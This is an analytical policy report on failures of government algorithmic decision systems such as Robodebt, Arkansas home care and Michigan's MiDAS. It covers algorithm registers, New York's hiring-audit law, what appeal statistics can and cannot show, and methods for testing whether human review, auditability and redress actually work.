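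Ombudsmen and auditors found real faults in three of these systems but stopped none of them, because they can only recommend changes and a determined agency can delay acting on them. Courts could give orders, but their record is also mixed, and the Dutch courts made matters worse for years. Court cases worked best when they threatened a system's whole method. They also depended on lawyers who were free to the client, since a Robodebt of A$2,000 or a cut of eleven care hours was too small to justify a commercial law firm's fees. Legal Aid of Arkansas was paid for 378.9 hours of work on the Jacobs case alone (Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016)).

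### Whether binding law was missing

The records mostly show officials breaking existing laws rather than a gap in the law, although people called for new laws on algorithms after each scandal. Australian law already based benefits on fortnightly income. The US Constitution already required notice and a chance to be heard, and Arkansas already had a statute on how to announce a rule. Dutch and European law already prohibited discrimination by nationality, and a Dutch court stopped SyRI under existing human rights law. In Australia and Arkansas, somebody had told officials in advance that they were breaking the rules.

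The strongest evidence for a gap in the law comes from the Netherlands. Its benefits law had no general clause allowing officials to spare a parent from a disproportionate demand until parliament added one in 2020. However, the highest court eventually interpreted the existing text as allowing such relief.

The victims mainly lacked a way to enforce the law for everyone it covered. A tribunal could cancel an individual Robodebt but could not stop the government from using the same method on others. Michigan's constitution promised due process, but until 2022 it was unclear whether people could win damages from the state for a violation. The state agency had in effect treated due process as optional, and the official summary of the *Bauserman* ruling calls a right without a remedy merely "a voluntary obligation".

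A general AI law might not have filled this gap, even if it had covered a scheme as simple as Robodebt. A duty to publish the method would have helped, but critics had worked the method out by 2017. A narrower rule requiring the agency to appeal or stop using a method once a tribunal found it unlawful would have had more effect. The royal commission made a milder recommendation, that the department keep track of tribunal rulings that raised significant legal issues and that the tribunal publish them.

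The Arkansas case is a warning about the limits of any procedural duty. The department only had to announce its algorithm properly to use it again. The law on notice gave recipients time and a chance to object, and they used both well, but whether 32 hours of care was enough for Bradley Ledgerwood was a funding question for legislators.

### What four scandals can't show

Case reports are good at explaining how failures happen. Documents and witnesses established that the benefits department let unfavourable rulings stand so that nobody could cite them, which no override rate would have revealed.

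These four cases don't show how often government systems fail. Inquiries examine disasters rather than systems that work, so all four cases would have gone badly whether 50 or 500 of every 1,000 systems harmed people. Some failures also never reach an inquiry because there are too few victims, or because the victims are too frightened to complain or don't know that software was involved.

For the same reason, it is risky to treat what the four have in common as the cause. All of them put much of the burden of proof on the person affected, but so do many tax and benefit systems that have caused no scandal. To learn whether that feature is dangerous, a researcher would have to compare systems with and without it, including those that caused no scandal. Arkansas is unusually well suited to such a comparison because other American states assess home care with tools from the same family as its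 algorithm, and some let staff adjust the result. If people in the states that allow adjustments lost fewer hours of care by mistake, that would be better evidence of the value of a nurse's discretion than another inquiry into a state that removed it.

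## Counts of disclosures and appeals

A researcher who wants to compare systems that caused scandals with systems that didn't needs a list of both. Several governments now publish one, usually called an algorithm register, that briefly describes each tool. Governments and tribunals also count appeals. Counts of register entries and of appeals both include ordinary systems that never reach an inquiry, but both are easy to misread.

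### How full the registers are

Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026), in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, map 27 efforts to open up governments' use of AI, some of them run by campaigners or universities. Four national governments have the best-known official lists:

| List | Entries | What obliges agencies to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 125 in April 2026 | Government policy, binding on central departments and their associated bodies |
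| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 in June 2026 | No law, only promises to parliament |
| Canadian algorithmic impact assessments | 18 in April 2024 | Government directive |
| US federal AI inventory | 2,133 for 2024 | Statute |

These totals don't show which government is most open, because each list counts different things. The Dutch register covers every level of government and includes simple rule-based tools. The American inventory covers only AI in federal agencies, but includes projects still in development. The British records are meant for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly.

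The British total has almost quadrupled since January 2025, when it was 33, according to a parliamentary committee. The UK government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool within the standard's scope that its departments had identified by March of that year. It did so, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. But the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, and the target leaves out any tool bought after March 2025 or not recognised by its department as an algorithm.

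The target also left out the bodies associated with departments, although they must follow the standard. UK government guidance only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part. British councils run housing benefit, so a council that uses a fraud score like Joan Pell's might never have to publish a record of it. A central department could also try to withhold a record, since the guidance exempts information that would help people game a system or would harm law enforcement.

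The Dutch register is much larger, and publishing in it is voluntary. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others, so about half the entries are for the least sensitive tools. Amsterdam has 69 entries. About 140 of the country's 342 municipalities have none, including Maastricht and Zwolle, and only two of the 25 regional public health services have published anything. Some of these bodies may have little or nothing to publish, but the register doesn't distinguish them from bodies that haven't yet published their algorithms.

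Estimating a register's coverage requires a second list of systems to compare it with, and a few Dutch bodies have made one. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025), the justice ministry, reported in July 2025 that it and the asylum ministry had published 14 high-risk or impactful systems (44 per cent) and still had 18 to publish. The government's enterprise agency identified 38 algorithms and published nine of them, according to a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. When the national audit office asked central government bodies in 2024 what AI they used, they named 433 systems, about 5 per cent of which were in the register.

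The bodies rated just 30 of their systems high-risk. The audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, pointed out that they have an incentive to choose a lower rating, which spares them the strict requirements of the EU AI Act. A ministry could therefore register every system it rates high-risk and still leave out a dangerous one it had rated lower.

Members of parliament asked whether registration should become a legal duty. The interior ministry declined for the time being in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), citing the growth in entries and departments' promises to register their high-risk systems by the end of that year. Officials had advised that a statute would slow the work and need an expensive system of supervision. The ministry did ask the government's internal auditors to test whether the register is complete. The ministry's position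 is reasonable as long as entries keep coming, and they have, with 675 in the register at the start of 2025. But it has no obvious way to deal with a municipality that doesn't take part.

Canada's directive requires departments to publish an impact assessment for each system it covers. By April 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden had found nearly 300 uses of AI in the federal government, which had published 18 assessments. Some of the gap is legitimate, because the directive leaves out older systems and tools that play no part in decisions about people. In November 2025 the government released a separate register of more than 400 AI systems in over 40 institutions. The government said the register was meant to improve efficiency, partly by keeping departments from building the same thing twice, and most of the systems in it may not need an assessment either. To work out what share of the required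 assessments has been published, someone would have to check which entries in the register fall under the directive.

Only the American inventory is required by statute, under a law passed in 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 20 agencies' inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15. The law exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't cover the states either, so the inventory would not have included MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection software.

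Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. The agency responsible for the policy counts 92 bodies as bound by it and compliant. In another count, 30 government bodies that might be covered had no statement the public could find. Some of the statements counted as compliant meet the policy's formal requirements but give readers very little information.

### The New York hiring law

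New York City went further than any of these governments by making publication a legal duty, enforced with fines. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. The law mainly affects private employers, so it is evidence about disclosure duties in general, not about how public agencies behave.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. It may keep using a tool with poor results, since the law requires only that people can see the results.

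For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, each fewer than one in twenty.

Wright and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the other 373 employers broke the law. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule what people concluded from the other factors. An employer whose recruiters read a score alongside a CV can decide that the score isn't the most important factor and that the law therefore doesn't apply. It doesn't have to tell anyone about this decision. An employer with no audit on its website may use no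 such tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may be ignoring the law.

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them probably also affects which audits get published. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, and American lawyers use a ratio below that as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. An employer that expects a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it, so the published audits can't be taken as typical, although most hiring tools may pass.

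The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department received two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected about three-quarters of them. The department had checked the websites of 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

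The count of two complaints is not reassuring, because applicants learn that software ranked them only from the notice, and the notice is among the things an employer in breach fails to post. An applicant who never gets an interview also has no reason to suspect that the employer skipped an audit rather than that another applicant was stronger.

The audit was mandatory, and its contents were fairly precisely defined, but employers were left to decide who was covered. A regulator with the power to demand a list of each employer's tools could have closed that gap without changing the audit. The city does something similar with its own agencies, which report their algorithmic tools every year to a central technology office under another statute, Local Law 35. The office guides the agencies and publishes the results. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), its report on 2025,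 includes a record number of agencies and tools. The agencies still decide what to report, but each has to respond to a named office every year, which makes it easy to notice when one sends nothing.

### What an outsider learns from one entry

A full register can still be of little use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried to find out from a single entry in an unnamed Dutch city's register how the system it described could go wrong. The entry describes Avola, a rule-based tool that applies the written law on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible.

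Readers of the entry learn which data Avola uses, which articles of law it applies, that a caseworker makes the final decision, and how to complain or request documents. They also learn that the city assessed the tool's impact on data protection and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments found or who took part.

The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. They used a method from industrial safety that starts with the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal. The analysts then map everyone who is supposed to prevent the loss, and ask how each could fail to act. Participants added what was missing from the map, and the researchers traced several routes to harm:

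- The population register holds an old address, so Avola recommends a refusal. The caseworker trusts a tool that "implements the law", or doesn't want to justify a departure from it, and refuses the claim.
- The claimant complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker who handled the case. If nobody adds up such complaints, the developers never learn that the same fault affects other people.
- An ombudsman asks how the city checked that Avola applies the law correctly. The rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them.
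- A campaign group considers going to court and can't find any error figures to use as evidence.

These are scenarios, and the researchers don't report that any of them happened. They were able to read the rights assessment and found no evidence in it that the city had violated anyone's rights. But the city had not tracked its errors, and where the form asked how it measured them, the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". An outsider who saw only "assessment: yes" in the register would probably have assumed a better assessment.

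The study explains why a count of register entries reveals so little, although with eight participants and one tool it can't establish how good registers are in general. Avola adds one to the Dutch total, and would add the same if the city had published the tool's error rate and how often caseworkers disagreed with it. If Pell's agency had an entry, she could learn from it that a caseworker makes every final decision, but not that the caseworker has sixty files a day.

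The ombudsman's staff, who cared how a decision affected the citizen, had a different objection. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The civil society staff asked sharper technical questions and would have known how to use the answers. This fits earlier researchers' suggestion that registers should be written for watchdogs who can use the details on other people's behalf. Registers also have some benefit inside agencies. To fill in an entry, an agency has to find out what software it runs and who is responsible for it, and de Troya and colleagues cite research in which registers had this disciplining effect.

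### How many people appeal

Few governments publish separate figures for appeals against decisions made with software, so the best evidence comes from benefits and health cover in general.

Personal Independence Payment is a British benefit for people whose disability or illness makes daily life harder. Since it began in 2013, claimants have appealed to a tribunal against about 8 per cent of the decisions that follow an assessment, and tribunals have overturned about 4 per cent, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. Although this means tribunals overturn about half of the decisions appealed, claimants win roughly two-thirds of hearings, because many appeals end before a hearing, when the claimant withdraws or the department concedes.

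Patients and doctors are also reluctant to appeal in American health cover. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a form of public health cover mainly for older people, and often require a doctor to get approval before treatment. In 2023 they refused 3.2 million requests. According to the health policy organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals and won at least partly in 81.7 per cent of the appeals. In Medicaid, patients of private plans appealed 11 per cent of such refusals in 2019 but won only 36 per cent of the appeals.

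A low number of appeals can mean that most people accept the decision, or that they find the process too daunting. A rising number is just as ambiguous. Requests for review of Australian aged-care decisions rose steeply after the new tool became mandatory. The tool may have made more mistakes than the old system, but people may also have learned from the publicity that they could request a review.

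### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

Neither the success rate of appeals nor the number of appeals shows how often a system's decisions are wrong. When appellants win 70 per cent of their cases, critics often conclude that most of the system's decisions are wrong, and defenders reply that hardly anybody appealed. For example, suppose two agencies each stop 10,000 people's payments in a year, and the tribunal always gets the answer right.

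| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals won | 140 | 140 |
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Payments stopped by mistake | 400 | 4,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 40% |

The two agencies have identical appeal statistics. In the first, 140 of the 400 wronged people appealed, or 35 per cent. In the second, only 3.5 per cent did, perhaps because its letters gave no reasons. The appeals show only that at least 140 decisions at each agency were wrong and at least 60 were right, so the error rate could be anywhere between 1.4 and 99.4 per cent.

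To narrow that range, somebody has to examine cases that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for Medicare Advantage. Doctors and coding experts reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and concluded that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Using the 81.7 per cent success rate of appeals as the error rate would have given a figure about six times too high. People with strong cases seem to appeal more often. The two figures come from different years, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends better records, not necessarily because the insurer misjudged the original ones, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

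In Michigan the gap was much smaller. Appeals had confirmed few of the fraud findings, and the unemployment agency later reversed most of those that nobody had appealed. The success rate of appeals was therefore a fair indication of how often the other findings were wrong. But without the later review, nobody could have known whether Michigan was like Medicare Advantage or much worse.

A low success rate on appeal does not prove that the original decisions were accurate. In Arkansas, disabled people lost nearly all their appeals because the hearing officer could not question the method, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the demands on parents for years before reversing its position. Appeal statistics measure how often decisions changed under the rules in force at the time, and those rules may be unjust.

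The share of all decisions overturned on appeal is a more useful figure. For the British disability benefit it is about 4 per cent, so tribunals overturned at least that proportion of decisions. An agency could prevent most of the misreadings by publishing the numbers of decisions, appeals, withdrawals and reversals together. It should also state how many other cases it reopened after losing, because an agency can lose repeated appeals without changing anything for other people, as happened with Robodebt.

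### Who doesn't appeal

Some people can't appeal because they don't know there is anything to appeal against. When a model selects a claimant for review, as in the British test on Universal Credit, the claimant may never hear of the model, and the selection usually isn't a decision a tribunal can examine. Others get a letter but don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about 40 per cent of insured American adults knew they could legally appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

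People who do know may still decide that an appeal isn't worth it. Pell would have to find her payslips and write a statement while she looked for a way to pay the rent. Somebody who has lost £15 a week might reasonably not bother, and somebody who will need the same office's goodwill next month may be afraid to appeal. Many of the people who depend on these decisions are ill, which makes appealing harder. The 90-year-old woman with dementia whose case changed the procedure in Arkansas had help from a legal aid lawyer.

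An agency can look for these people in its own records. Suppose it stopped payments to 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom need an interpreter, and that those 2,000 brought ten of the 200 appeals. Their appeal rate is 0.5 per cent, and everyone else's is about 2.4 per cent. It seems more likely that they couldn't read the letter than that the agency makes fewer mistakes about them. The agency could find out by phoning fifty of them with an interpreter.

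## How to test whether one safeguard works

The agency could phone fifty claimants to find out whether they understood its letter. It could also check its caseworkers directly by finding out what they do when a fraud flag is wrong. Two European regulators have published advice on how to do this.

### What the regulators recommend

*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced guidance on how to make human intervention more than symbolic. The guidance, published in July 2025, covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. It tells organisations to monitor figures such as the override rate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The March 2025 consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human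 Intervention* (2025), describes possible tests in detail.

The EDPS published its paper on human oversight two months after the Dutch guidance. In May 2026 it turned the advice into a list of boxes to tick, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which it wrote for the EU's own institutions. The recommendations in all three documents call for three kinds of evidence:

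| Evidence | Dutch draft | EDPS paper | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Written policy, training | Training that includes past system failures | Documented roles, mandatory training |
| Capacity | Enough time, freedom to overrule without punishment | Enough time, decent working conditions | A maximum workload per shift, authority to halt the whole system |
| Performance | Override rate, planted errors, decisions made without the algorithm | Outside audits, samples of past decisions, simulated errors | Error detection rate, logged overrides, planted errors, samples of the logs |

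Documents are the easiest evidence to produce. A certificate shows that Joan Pell's caseworker took a course, but not that the caseworker would notice a late wage payment.

Evidence of capacity can prove that oversight is impossible, but only evidence of performance shows whether a reviewer catches mistakes. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. Even with only five reports, that person could still approve them all unread.

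None of these documents sets a pass mark. The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool that isn't designed to assess compliance formally, so an agency that ticked every box would not have proved that it obeys the law. Agencies are supposed to measure their error detection rate, but the checklist doesn't specify what rate would be good enough. Organisations that commented on the Dutch draft wanted the regulator to clarify the legal status of the final guidance, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

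### Why the override rate misleads

Because agencies can easily count overrides, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. On its own, the rate can make a bad team look better than a good one. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 cases, of which the software got 800 wrong, and every override reverses the software's decision.

| | Team A | Team B |
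|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 2% | 10% |
| Software errors caught | 150 | 80 |
| Error detection rate | 19% | 10% |
| Correct decisions reversed | 50 | 920 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 700 | 1,640 |

Team B's reviewers caught no more errors than they would have by picking cases at random. A random 1,000 cases would have included about a tenth of the 800 errors, or 80. After their review, there were more than twice as many wrong decisions as the software had made alone. A manager who saw only the override rates might still praise the team for thinking independently. Team A missed four errors in five, which is poor, but it caught about nine times as many as it would have by picking 200 cases at random.

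The two regulators' definitions could give different results for Team B. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), which accompanied a letter to the Dutch tax authority, intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer, determines the consequences. Team B's reviewers determined the consequences in 1,000 cases, so they might meet this definition if they were trained and had all the relevant information. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which Team B clearly fails to provide. The Dutch definition helps settle whether Article 22 applies, but an agency could satisfy it and still leave claimants worse off.

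A team's average can also hide people whose files nobody reads. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, includes a case study of managers using recruitment software. They looked closely at applicants the software marked green but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. Pell's caseworker might similarly read files that score 81 and confirm those that score 95 without reading them. Her agency should therefore calculate the detection rate separately for each range of scores.

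### Finding the errors that nobody caught

An agency doesn't know in advance that 800 of its cases are wrong, but investigators can estimate the number by reinvestigating a random sample of the decisions that reviewers confirmed.

Team A confirmed 9,800 decisions. Suppose investigators recheck 500 of them and find 33 wrong. Allowing for chance, probably between 4.7 and 9.1 per cent of all confirmed decisions are wrong, or about 465 to 895 cases. The investigators also recheck all 200 overrides and find that 150 were right. Team A therefore caught 150 errors and missed between 465 and 895, which gives a detection rate of 14 to 24 per cent.

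The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of files checked. The EDPS suggests checking a fixed share of the logs, for example 10 per cent, but that can be more files than necessary in a large office and too few in a small one. Twenty caseworkers with the same workload as Pell's caseworker would get through about 260,000 files a year, so a 10 per cent sample would mean rechecking 26,000. Rechecking 500 confirmed flags and 500 overrides would be enough. At half an hour each, that would take 500 hours, compared with the nearly 35,000 hours the caseworkers spend on their reviews. In an office that handles only 200 flags a year, a 10 per cent sample is 20 files, which is too few to show much.

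The investigators also have to phone people like Pell's old employer, because rereading the log would only lead them to repeat the caseworker's mistake.

The EDPS points out that rechecks come too late to prevent harm. It recommends checking more files where the system is less certain and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

Agencies can also add randomly chosen people to the caseworker's queue, so that she can't assume the algorithm selected everyone in it. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch public body that does this when it chooses clients for extra help. Its advisers see neither the scores nor which clients were chosen at random. One official told the researchers that staff who see only offenders start to believe people are inclined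 to offend.

The study can't show how common the practice is, because the researchers interviewed only eleven organisations, and fewer than half of those they surveyed answered most of the questions. In a fraud office, random cases would also reveal some fraud the model misses. But they would put people under suspicion for no reason, so the first check should be light and shouldn't interrupt anyone's payments.

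### Planting errors

Planting errors in case files is a faster test than rechecking old cases when investigators would have to trace former employers, because the testers already know which files are wrong. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "mystery shopping" and suggests that organisations repeatedly slip misleading data or wrong outputs into reviewers' work to see whether the reviewers notice.

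Security staff who screen X-ray images are already tested with software that adds a fake threat to an image at an unpredictable moment. The screener then learns whether she spotted it. The EDPS recommends this method for keeping reviewers alert but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

Suppose testers plant 100 wrong fraud flags in the caseworkers' queues over three months, and the caseworkers reject 19 of them. The best estimate of their detection rate is 19 per cent, but a different set of 100 would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error, a measure of this uncertainty, is the square root of 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 100, or about four percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far in each direction. With a standard adjustment for small samples, it runs from roughly 13 to 28 per cent.

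Managers can conclude from this that their caseworkers miss most errors of the kinds tested, but they can't tell from a test of this size whether a new course has raised the detection rate from 19 to 25 per cent. If they planted 400 errors and the caseworkers again caught 19 per cent, the interval would be about half as wide, running from 15 to 23 per cent.

The results are even less informative about individual caseworkers. If each of twenty caseworkers gets five of the planted errors, one who normally catches 19 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of catching none. Catching none could therefore be bad luck, and is not a fair reason to discipline someone.

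Testers also need files in which they know the flag is right. Otherwise a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. Given 100 wrong flags and 100 right ones, Team B would probably reject about ten of each, which would show that its reviewers can't tell right flags from wrong ones.

### The limits of planted errors

Staff may learn to recognise the planted files. If they all arrive on the first Monday of the month, caseworkers will take more care that day, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the timing and by copying old cases in which an appeal proved the flag wrong, with names and dates changed. They should also compare the results with a recheck of real cases. If caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 19 per cent of the real ones, either they have learned to recognise the planted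 files or the planted errors are too easy to find.

An invented claimant has no former employer to phone, so the test could penalise a caseworker for making the call that would have cleared Pell. To avoid this, the testers have to put a working phone number in the file and have one of their own people answer it.

Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. If nobody at the agency realised that late final wages raise the score, no planted file would include them. The random recheck has a better chance of finding such a fault because it uses real cases.

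If a caseworker missed an error planted in a real person's file, it could leave that person unable to pay rent. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends such tests only when they don't harm anyone or make the reviewers' own work worse. Pell's agency should therefore use invented claimants and make sure the software can't send letters or change payments in their names. Real claimants might still wait slightly longer while staff deal with the invented ones.

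Monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns. A handbook for Polish job centres told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and one trainer warned them not to correct people's profiles because the ministry would check. The EDPS wants agencies to record and analyse every override, which could have the same effect if managers ignore cases where reviewers wrongly confirmed the algorithm's output.

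A simpler test, which both regulators suggest and which needs no invented people, is to have reviewers decide some cases without the software's output. Pell's agency could hide the score on a random selection of flagged files, much as researchers did in the Wisconsin bail trial. If caseworkers stopped payments in 40 per cent of the cases without a score and 95 per cent of those with one, the score would clearly be strongly influencing their decisions. The agency would still have to investigate the files to learn which group of decisions was more accurate.

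### Whether an outsider can reproduce a decision

The equivalent test for auditability is whether an outsider can reproduce a past decision from the records. An auditor picks fifty decisions at random from the past two years, and the agency hands over everything it kept about them. For Pell's case, the auditor reruns the archived model to check whether the score is 87, then retraces the caseworker's review from the logs.

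The auditor should report these two steps separately, because an agency may have kept perfect records of the software but hardly any of the caseworker's reasons. If the software is a language model, it may give a different answer each time, so the agency also needs to keep the text the caseworker read.

Suppose the auditor can fully reproduce 45 of the 50 decisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all the agency's decisions that can be fully reproduced is then about 79 to 96 per cent. The five failures may be more informative than the total. If they all date from the month before a software update, the agency probably overwrote the old model, which would mean nobody can check any decision from that time.

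Reproducing the decision doesn't show that it was right, since the archived model would give Pell 87 again. The auditor can learn more by removing the late wages from her data and rerunning the model. If the score drops to 41, the auditor can try the same change on other people who had just switched jobs, and may find that the fault affects all of them.

The Dutch tax authority would probably have struggled with this test in 2025. It told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens about more than 100 tools it used to select cases for attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. For over 15 per cent of them, it didn't know when it had started using the tool. For more than a quarter, it either didn't know or didn't state how many selection rules the tool contained, and without that number an auditor can't be sure of having reproduced a selection.

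The tax authority later said that it had more documentation, some of it unfinished or not yet in use. It also reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of the tools. The regulator replied that the tax authority still had to assess whether the intervention was meaningful.

### Whether wrong decisions get corrected

The regulators say less about testing redress. The Dutch draft recommends tracking complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, and the EDPS checklist includes an accessible way to appeal. Neither includes a measure of how long people wait for a correction or how many wrong decisions are never corrected.

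An agency should measure the wait from the day it wrongly stopped a payment to the day the claimant has the money. The wait will look shorter than it is if the agency counts only closed cases. Suppose 100 people wrongly lose their payments in January. The agency repays 40 of them after ten days, and the other 60 are still waiting in July. The average wait for closed cases is ten days. It would be more honest to report that 40 per cent had their money after one month and still only 40 per cent after six.

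To measure the share of wrong decisions that get corrected, the agency needs to count people who never appealed, some of whom the random recheck will find. If investigators find 33 wrong decisions and four of those claimants have already got their money back, redress has reached 12 per cent of the people in the sample who needed it. With only 33 cases, the true figure could be from 5 to 27 per cent, but even 27 per cent would be poor. The agency must then repay the other 29 claimants.

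The last test is whether the agency finds other people affected by the same fault. After Pell wins her appeal, an outsider searches the logs for claimants whose final wages arrived late and finds 40 more. If the agency has reopened only Pell's case, it has corrected one of 41 cases. Somebody outside the agency should define the search, because the agency could otherwise limit it to people who worked for Pell's old employer and report that it found nobody else.

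### When staff work to the test

People judged by a number often find ways to improve it without doing the job better. The EDPS cites Robodebt, where performance targets put the volume of debt notices ahead of their accuracy and many employees processed notices without a proper review. An oversight target could backfire too. If Pell's agency told caseworkers to override 5 per cent of flags, they could override every twentieth flag without opening any files.

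| Measure | Easy way to cheat | What makes cheating harder |
|---|---|---|
| Training completed | Click through the course | Test staff on files with known errors |
| Override rate | Reject files at random | Check how many overrides were right |
| Minutes per file | Leave the file open | Look for phone calls and other signs of work |
| Planted errors caught | Learn to recognise the planted files | Have outsiders write them and vary the timing |
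| Decisions reproduced | Prepare a few perfect files | Let the auditor choose the files |
| Time to correction | Persuade people to withdraw | Count everyone whose payment the agency wrongly stopped |
| Errors found in a random recheck | Define "error" narrowly | Have outsiders set the definition |

The random recheck is the hardest of these to cheat. A caseworker can't know which files investigators will choose months later, so the only way to do well is to decide all of them carefully. Its weak point is the definition of an error. The agency could count Pell's case as correct because the payroll data did show two employers in April, while an outside auditor would ask whether she was entitled to the money.

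Reproducing past decisions is also fairly hard to fake if the auditor chooses the files, because an agency can't easily recreate data it deleted a year ago. Tests with planted errors are easier to cheat on, but they are quick and can show managers which mistakes staff overlook. Caseworkers have less reason to cheat if the agency uses the results of these tests only to improve the screen and the workload, and judges the office by the recheck.

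## How country rankings weigh binding law against voluntary principles

An auditor could test Joan Pell's agency with a few hundred files, but nobody has run such tests in 135 countries. Organisations that rank countries on AI governance rely mostly on public documents instead. They combine many indicators of AI rules and practice into a governance index, which gives each country one score. They have to decide how many more points to give a statute than a guideline, and how many to give either if officials ignore it.

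### How four indices score a country

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to covering Pell's three safeguards. Its first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), included human oversight, transparency, and access to remedy and redress among its 19 topics. Each topic had three "pillars" of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society groups. Frameworks include laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines, so a statute and a guideline earned points under the same heading.

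*Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025) explains how that edition combined the pillars. Frameworks counted for 40 per cent of the score, government actions for 40 and work done outside government for 20. The index also multiplied a country's results by a coefficient based on general measures such as the rule of law, regulatory quality and control of corruption, with a minimum of 0.25. A country with 80 points for its frameworks would keep all 80 with a coefficient of 1, but only 20 with the minimum.

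This is a reasonable discount for countries where laws in general mean little. But it can't distinguish an AI law that officials obey from one they ignore in the same country. Australia does well on most measures of the rule of law, but it still ran Robodebt for years.

The second edition of the index came out on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Its publisher, a South African think tank called the Global Center on AI Governance, says in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that the pillars are now AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions". The policy pillar covers both rules and their implementation, and researchers now distinguish more sharply between the two. They look for evidence of implementation such as institutions, budgets, monitoring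 systems and consultations. The centre reports binding and non-binding frameworks separately, but its announcement doesn't state whether a binding one earns more points or how much each pillar counts.

The second index comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, which published its 2026 edition in three volumes. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2022) explains the general method. Researchers write a detailed narrative report on each country from public sources, then use it to rate the country's policies and practices on 12 metrics. In earlier editions, one metric was whether a country had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and another was whether it was carrying them out. A government could therefore earn credit for endorsing a text that no court can enforce. A legal right to algorithmic transparency also earned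 credit, but as only one of the 12 metrics.

The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. The 2025 edition covers 195 countries with 69 indicators in six pillars, one of which is governance. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain that some governments may regulate AI by law while others use "soft law" (non-binding rules) to reach similar goals. The index is meant to accommodate both. A separate pillar for public sector adoption measures whether a government tests and uses AI, not whether anybody checks the results. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) accordingly lists the index with those of AI development and adoption, not those of governance.

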